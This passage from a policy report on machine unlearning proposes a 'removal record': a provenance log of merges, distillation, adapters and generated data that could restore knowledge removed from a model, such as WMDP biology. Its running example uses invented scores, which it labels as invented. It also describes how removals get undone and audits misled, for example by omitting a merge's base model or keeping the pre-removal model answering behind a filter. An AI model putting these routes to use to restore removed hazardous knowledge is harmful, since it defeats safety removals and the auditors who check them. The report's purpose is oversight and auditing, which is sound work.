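There is little public evidence of compliance. Everalbum, which had changed its name to Paravision, filed a report a year after the order. The report's one sentence on deletion stated that the company had sent the FTC the required confirmations. The report also said that the technology Paravision sells "was not trained on" information collected through the app. The claim about training would also be true of a student model distilled from an old model using public photos. There is no indication that Paravision made such a student, but a regulator who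 wanted to rule it out would have to ask about teacher models and starting weights as well as training data.

The FTC may now be using this remedy less. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. Law360 reports that the settlement does not require anyone to delete data, whereas deletion was a common remedy under the FTC's previous chair, Lina Khan. Clarifai told the FTC and a member of Congress in April that it had deleted the photos and any models trained on them. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), nobody outside the company knows whether models derived from the deleted ones still exist elsewhere.

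### Voluntary records

Many developers publish a model card, a short description of a model's training, uses and limits. But Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study by Liang and colleagues in which only 44.2 per cent of models on Hugging Face's public site had one.

The most direct public record of a model's ancestry is the optional base-model field in Hugging Face's model cards. Uploaders can name one or more base models and state whether the new model is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy, but the field has no option for a teacher model used in distillation. As with an adapter's configuration file, the name may not identify the exact version of the base model.

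A software bill of materials lists the components of a program so that users can check them for known faults. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI models. CycloneDX can list the components from which another was derived, and SPDX can link a model to the datasets used to train it. Either could record a merge or a generated dataset. A teacher model is easier to leave out, because it is not ordinarily considered a component of the finished model.

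Some companies publish more in their technical reports than any of these rules require. Cohere disclosed its merges, Beam's developers disclosed their safety teacher, and Thomson Reuters disclosed its base model. These reports show that such disclosure is commercially possible for at least some companies. But each developer chose what to include, so readers can't conclude that a model wasn't merged just because its report doesn't mention a merge.

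The table compares what each rule or document covers. "Partly disclosed" means the developer has to report the step only in some cases, or can report it without naming the other model. The entries for the two voluntary records in the last rows assume that the developer fills in every relevant field.

| Instrument | Distillation | Generated data | Merging | Reused adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Documentation Form*, mostly for authorities | Partly disclosed | Disclosed | Partly disclosed | Not asked for |
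| EU public summary | Partly disclosed | Partly disclosed | Partly disclosed | Not asked for |
| California, AB 2013 | Partly disclosed | Partly disclosed | Not asked for | Not asked for |
| California, SB 53 | Not asked for | Not asked for | Not asked for | Not asked for |
| Hugging Face base-model field | Not asked for | Not asked for | Disclosed | Partly disclosed |
| Software bill of materials for AI | Not asked for | Partly disclosed | Partly disclosed | Partly disclosed |

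## What a removal record should list

A removal record is a document in which a developer states what they removed from a model, how they removed it, and what they did to the model before and after. It could make the developer in the running example report all four later steps, which none of the existing rules or documents would do.

A useful record has to be selective, because listing everything that influenced a model would be impractical. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system of AI agents that reads papers, model cards and code to find the models and datasets behind a release. For four well-documented releases, it found 1,654 links that another AI model could verify, and in several cases the developers had not known about them.

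### Three questions for each step

The case for disclosing a step is strongest when the step could have brought the removed knowledge back, tests on the finished model could miss this, and recording it would be little burden for the developer. The table sorts the steps by these three criteria. It is a proposal based on the experiments on each route, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it.

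| Step after the removal | Could it bring the knowledge back? | Would tests on the finished model show it? | When to declare it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, or adding a weight difference | Yes, if any of the weights come from a model with the knowledge | A relearning test probably would, but a question-and-answer test might not | Always |
| Distilling from a model's probabilities, or using it as a reference in reinforcement learning | Possibly in part for skills; unknown for facts | Large effects, yes; fragments, perhaps not | Always |
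| Keeping the pre-removal model or a detachable removal in the working system | Yes, all of it | Only if the tester uses the system as customers do | Always |
| Attaching an old adapter | Yes, if it stored the knowledge or the removal only suppressed it | Yes, if the tester attaches the adapter | If its original base had the knowledge, or its base or training data is unknown |
| Training on generated text | Yes, if the text states the knowledge; otherwise mainly by reviving a residue | Usually | If the model that wrote or reworded it had the knowledge or is unknown |
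| Using a model to select training data | There is little evidence | Usually | If that model had the knowledge and the data is close to the removed subject |
| Quantizing, or training on screened human text | Only by reviving a residue | Yes, at little cost | If the removal was by unlearning |
| Using a model only to evaluate the result | No | Not applicable | Never |

A removal record should list every merge, even when the developer believes that all the merged models are clean. An exception for clean models would rely on the developer's judgement of which models are clean, and the record is meant to catch mistakes in that judgement.

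The hardest decision is whether to list models that select data. Adhikesaven and colleagues found only 28 links in which one model's weights came from another's, and 350 in which something upstream, usually a model, had generated, filtered or otherwise processed training data. For instance, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 was trained on mathematical web pages chosen by a classifier that had learned from a Llama model's ratings. A record that covered only inherited weights would miss most of this influence, but a classifier that picks pages of mathematics is very unlikely to pass on a laboratory method.

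The work of disclosure also varies, and it takes little staff time if the training software writes the entries. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a pipeline that writes a manifest at each of five stages, from continued training to benchmark tests, and keeps one copy with that stage's files and another in a central registry. Developers should record this information during training rather than wait until someone asks for it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that training involves randomness, so nobody can reconstruct a checkpoint's history by running the training again.

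A public record is also a security risk, because an attacker who reads that a merge undid half of a removal will know which model to try. The record should identify the δ file by its hash and leave out δ itself, since anyone with both δ and θ_clean could recover θ_old.

### The record as a graph

*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing a model's ancestry as a graph. Each point is a model, dataset, benchmark, website or AI service, and each arrow shows that one of these influenced another. The 13 types of arrow include data generation, distillation and "model adaptation", which covers fine-tuning, adapters, quantization and merging. An arrow can also have a date and a quotation as evidence.

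A removal record could use the same structure with some additions. Merging needs its own type of arrow, because the share of each model matters. Each item also needs a mark showing whether the developer made it before or after the removal, and another showing whether it is exposed, meaning the removed knowledge could have reached it from any of its sources. An item is exposed if it was made from a model with the knowledge or from another exposed item. Only a further removal followed by tests clears the exposed mark.

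The two marks can differ. In the running example, the mathematics team finished its model after the removal, so the model looks safe by date alone, but it is exposed because the team started from θ_old.

The next table lists the items in the running example. The scores are invented and are for WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gets about 25 per cent right.

| Item | Made from | Before or after the removal | Exposed? | Score |
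|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ_old | Original training data | Before | Has the knowledge | 64% |
| θ_clean | θ_old, by unlearning | Result of the removal | No | 26% |
| Answer set | θ_old's answers, without biology | Before | Yes | – |
| Formatting adapter | Training on θ_old | Before | Yes | – |
| Maths model | Further training of θ_old | After | Yes | 63% |
| Model 1 | θ_clean, taught by θ_old | After | Yes | 27% |
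| Model 2 | Model 1 and the answer set | After | Yes | 27% |
| Model 3 | Model 2 and the maths model | After | Yes | 31% |
| Model 4 | Model 3 and the formatting adapter | After | Yes | 31% |

Each of the four steps then has its own entry. These settings and results are invented too.

| Field | Distillation | Generated data | Merge | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | θ_clean | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
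| Other source | Teacher: θ_old | 40,000 answers written by θ_old | Maths model, trained from θ_old | Rank-16 adapter, original base θ_old |
| Score of the source, or of the model behind it | 64% | 64% | 63% | 64% |
| Method | On-policy, programming prompts | Ordinary fine-tuning | Plain average, 0.5 each | Separate file, full strength |
| Screening | Biology removed from prompts | Biology removed from questions and answers | Not possible | Training reports searched, no biology found |
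| Share of the removal left in the weights | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Score after the step | 27% | 27% | 31% | 31% |
| Relearning steps to reach 50% (θ_clean: 900) | 850 | 840 | 300 | 290 |

A real entry would also have a date and a hash for every model and file. In this example, the score rises by only five points over four steps, while the relearning time falls by two thirds, and nearly all of that drop happens at the merge. The CLIP experiment on forgotten aeroplanes makes this pattern plausible, but nobody has measured it in a language model.

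Hashes can also reveal later changes to the record. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reviews systems that store datasets, scripts, settings and weights in a Merkle graph, in which each item's hash depends on the hashes of its sources. If someone changed the maths model's recorded base from θ_old to θ_clean, the hashes of Models 3 and 4 would no longer match. A merge that nobody recorded would leave no mismatch, because the hashes cover only what the developer entered. Signatures help establish responsibility. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes in-toto, a framework that generates a signed record of each step in a process.

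Developers could make a removal record by adding the two marks and the test results to an AI bill of materials, so they would not need an entirely new format. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published recommended minimum contents for these bills. They include hashes, dependency relationships and model lineage, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) in *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*.

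### The omission that would mislead an auditor most

One way to judge the importance of each field is to delete it and consider what an auditor would then conclude. Suppose the merge entry doesn't give the maths model's base. The auditor sees an in-house model that a team finished after the removal, and reasonably assumes that it started from θ_clean. Leaving aside the two earlier steps, the merge would then be

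½θ_clean + ½(θ_clean + μ) = θ_clean + ½μ

which keeps the whole removal, whereas the real merge keeps only half. The auditor would have no reason to suspect a problem, and the score of 31 per cent might not raise one.

The other omissions do less harm. If the record omits the merge coefficient, the auditor still knows that the merge weakened the removal, but not by how much. The auditor can take the teacher's score of 64 per cent as a warning even if the teacher isn't named. The adapter's original base matters less because attaching an adapter leaves the removal in the weights.

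Mistakes about base models are common. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) checked a random sample of 80 public adapters. An adapter passed if its declared base matched the intended model exactly and it changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Only 7.5 per cent passed, and 66 per cent of the adapters that would load had the wrong base. One adapter, listed for Llama 3.1, had been trained on Llama 3. Merging it with others lowered the model's score on school mathematics by 21.7 points, compared with 9.2 points for a merge of adapters that had passed.

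Their check relies on declared names, so it would not tell θ_old from θ_clean if both had the same name. Many outside models have no declared name to check. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6 per cent of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face had a base-model tag. A developer who merges with a model of unknown ancestry should mark it as exposed until a test suggests otherwise.

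An auditor can check some of these entries. *modelDNA* (2026) presents a method that estimates each model's share in a merge from small samples of the models' weights, and tests it on merges with public configurations. The method could expose a false coefficient in a merge of clearly different models, but θ_old and θ_clean may be too similar for it to work. The auditor would then need both full sets of weights.

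Outside the running example, a developer could make a worse omission by not mentioning that the pre-removal model is still answering questions. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a system that works this way by design. It measures how much less likely the unlearned model finds an answer than the original did, averaged over the answer's tokens:

G = (1/n) Σ_t [ln p_old(y_t) − ln p_clean(y_t)]

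A large G means the answer contains something the unlearning suppressed. The original model drafts a reply to the user's question. If G is above a threshold, the system rejects the draft and has the original model generate another, with the rejected draft's content words blocked.

This preserves more of the original model's ability, and on a benchmark of invented authors it also improved forgetting. But all the removed knowledge remains in the service, and only the threshold blocks access to it. An auditor could not tell this from a record that covered only how the developer trained θ_clean.

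### Carrying a later removal through to the students

A developer can also follow the graph forwards, from a teacher to the students that learned from it. If the developer later decides that the teacher should lose its knowledge of chemistry, each student in an ordinary pipeline will need its own removal or complete retraining. A teacher is usually one set of weights shaped by all its training data, so the chemistry data could have influenced any of its answers.

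An earlier method, SISA, splits the training data into parts, trains a separate small model on each part and combines their predictions. To remove a document, the developer returns only the model trained on it to a checkpoint saved before that training, and retrains from there without the document. Ordinary distillation undoes this separation, because each student model learns from the combined predictions of all the teacher models. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* proposes a method called PURGE, which builds on SISA, to avoid this problem.

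In PURGE, no two student models share a teacher. Suppose a student has three teachers. The first labels the first chunk of the student's data, the first two together label the second chunk, and all three label the third. If the developer later removes a document from the second teacher, they restore the checkpoint from just before the second chunk and retrain the student on the second and third chunks, with new labels from the corrected teacher. The other students don't change.

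With N student models, c teachers for each and r checkpointed slices in each chunk, the researchers calculate that retraining the students is faster than under ordinary SISA distillation by a factor of

N × (6c²r + 6c) / (4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3)

With 32 teachers and 32 students, c is 1 and the factor is 32. With a single student that learns from all 32 teachers one after another, and r = 1, the factor is only about 1.5. Times measured on handwritten digits closely matched the formula. Accuracy was about the same with 32 students, at 97.16 per cent of digits for PURGE and 97.08 per cent for ordinary SISA distillation. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, both scored around 26 to 27 per cent, but the teacher scored only 30.5 per cent.

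PURGE is better suited to deleting one person's photo than to removing a whole subject. If a developer scatters documents at random over 32 parts and later removes 100 documents, the expected number of untouched parts is 32 × (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3, so almost everything needs retraining. Removing knowledge of pathogens could involve far more than 100 documents. To limit the retraining, the developer would have to put them all in one part from the start, which requires already knowing what they will want to remove. Large language models also gain much of their ability from training one network on all the data, and nobody has shown that PURGE works for them.

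### Whether testing the finished model is enough

A developer might object that a model's history is irrelevant if the finished model passes its tests. For hazardous knowledge, this is a good argument, because the danger depends on what people can get out of the model, however the knowledge got there. If an auditor could have only one, a thorough test would be more useful than a complete record.

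In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue that an auditor can never confirm unlearning from the weights alone and can check only the procedure. Each training step changes the weights by the average effect of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same effect. A developer who wants to avoid unlearning an example could therefore replace the batches that contained it with others in the training log and claim to have reached the same weights without it.

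The argument is strong when somebody wants a company to stop using their data, but weaker for knowledge about pathogens, because two identical models are equally dangerous whatever data they were trained on.

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a cryptographic proof that a developer ran the unlearning correctly and that the deleted item is not in the new training set. Filtered answers from the old model, θ_old, could pass the second check even if they carry the removed knowledge, because none of the removed documents is among them. To prevent this, the proof would also have to cover where the training data came from.

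The better reason to keep a history is that tests are incomplete, and the record shows which ones to run. An evaluator who knows that the last merge included weights from θ_old will run a relearning test, even if the question-and-answer score has barely moved, and one who knows about the adapter will test the model with it attached.

The result also needs a control, because a test can mislead badly without one. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned small language models on a set of documents, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. A test for distinguishing those 200 from documents the model has never seen should then do no better than chance, a score of 0.5. With one model and a collection of books, the test scored 0.257, so the model failed even though the fine-tuning had left the documents out. The comparison documents seem to have been the problem,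 because the score moved to 0.523 when the researchers drew them from the same pool as the 200.

They also gave both the original and the retrained models a routine update with 200 new records, to measure how much results change without any deletion. A developer could apply the same idea after each step in a removal record by repeating the step with a source that never had the knowledge. This would take a lot of compute for a large distillation round but little for a merge.

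Repeating the removal tests after every listed step helps find the cause of a problem. If the developer tests only Model 4 and it fails, they can't tell whether to redo the merge or drop the adapter. A reasonable compromise would be to run a question-and-answer test after every listed step, and the slower relearning test only on the final system and after each step that must always be declared. Tiwary and colleagues' G could be a further check, since a fall in G on the removed material suggests that the model is returning to its old answers. The developer should compare each result with the result for θ_clean as well as the previous model, because several small rises from one model to the next can each look like chance.

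### Trade secrets and confidential disclosure

Developers may regard the identity of a teacher model as a trade secret. Hong and colleagues expect such resistance to disclosure, and mention an Apple on-device model whose technical report does not name its teacher. Some reasons for secrecy deserve less sympathy, such as having trained on a competitor's outputs without permission.

An auditor can judge much of the risk without the teacher's name. The public record could list the teacher as "Teacher A", with its score on the removed subject and whether the developer made it before or after the removal. Only the auditor would receive the name, along with access to the weights to confirm the score. The public entry should not include an ordinary hash of the teacher's weights, because anyone could hash the well-known open models and look for a match. Adding a secret random number before hashing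 prevents this, and the developer can share the number privately with the auditor.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests borrowing a practice from company mergers, in which people examine sensitive documents in isolated "clean rooms" and "clean teams" do not share what they learn with colleagues who have a conflict of interest. Giving auditors access to AI models is riskier than giving them access to financial accounts. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that wider access to weights and training pipelines could lead to catastrophic misuse. An auditor who has to test θ_old should therefore test it on the developer's computers, without taking a copy.

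Some teacher models are available only through another company's online service. The developer then has no weights to hash, and the company may change the model without notice. The best available entry is the model's exact name, the dates of use and a score measured on those dates. A low score may not mean the model lacks the knowledge, since the service may refuse questions about pathogens that the model could answer.

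The marks should be disclosed even when other details are confidential. Customers who plan to merge the model with others, or train a student model on its answers, need to know that it is exposed, even if they never learn which teacher model was responsible.

### Where the record can stop

Another objection is that a model's lineage has no natural end. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. A developer who trains on web pages is therefore training on the output of models that nobody can name. According to Hong and colleagues, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 repeated false statements that Claude 3 had made up, because the training data included web pages with Claude 3's output. Hong and colleagues also found a Llama model several steps back in the lineage of OLMo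 3, whose developers had avoided using Llama directly because of its licence. OLMo 3 had trained on prompts from a dataset that included questions from another dataset, which Llama had reworded.

This objection rules out demanding a model's complete ancestry, but a removal record can start at the removal. The removal was supposed to deal with everything the model had learned by then, so the record needs to cover only the sources added afterwards. If the developer removed the knowledge by filtering the training data and training a new model, the record starts at the beginning of that training.

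Each of those sources has its own ancestors. Hong and colleagues stop tracing when they reach a website, an AI service, an unknown item or another foundation model, whose ancestry can be mapped separately. That rule keeps the work manageable, but a removal record that stopped at "foundation model: θ_old" without giving that model's test score would leave out the most important fact about it.

A better cut-off would be any source that someone has tested for the removed knowledge. The right test depends on how the developer used the source. A student learns only from its teacher's outputs, so a low score on questions is fairly good evidence that the teacher had little to pass on. A merge also copies whatever is in the weights, including suppressed knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's answers. A model used in a merge should therefore have passed a relearning test, or the developer should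 trace it back to its own removal. Developers can't question an adapter or a dataset directly, so the entry has to go back one more step, to the adapter's base or the model that wrote the data.

For general web text, the collection date and a description of the filter should be enough. A filter can catch pages that state the removed knowledge. The remaining risk is that the knowledge transfers through text that doesn't mention it. This kind of transfer has been weak between unrelated models even in experiments with a single teacher model, and web text mixes the output of many models.

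Even with a cut-off, a record can become too long to read. Hong and colleagues' map of OLMo 3 has 681 items and 1,357 links, and a developer could easily hide one merge among that many harmless entries. The format should therefore require developers to list exposed sources first, followed by the steps after which the test results changed most, so that a customer who reads only the first page still finds the merge with the maths model. The rest can go in a file for auditors to search with software. Adhikesaven and colleagues already use database-style queries to find particular patterns in a graph of 9,112 links.
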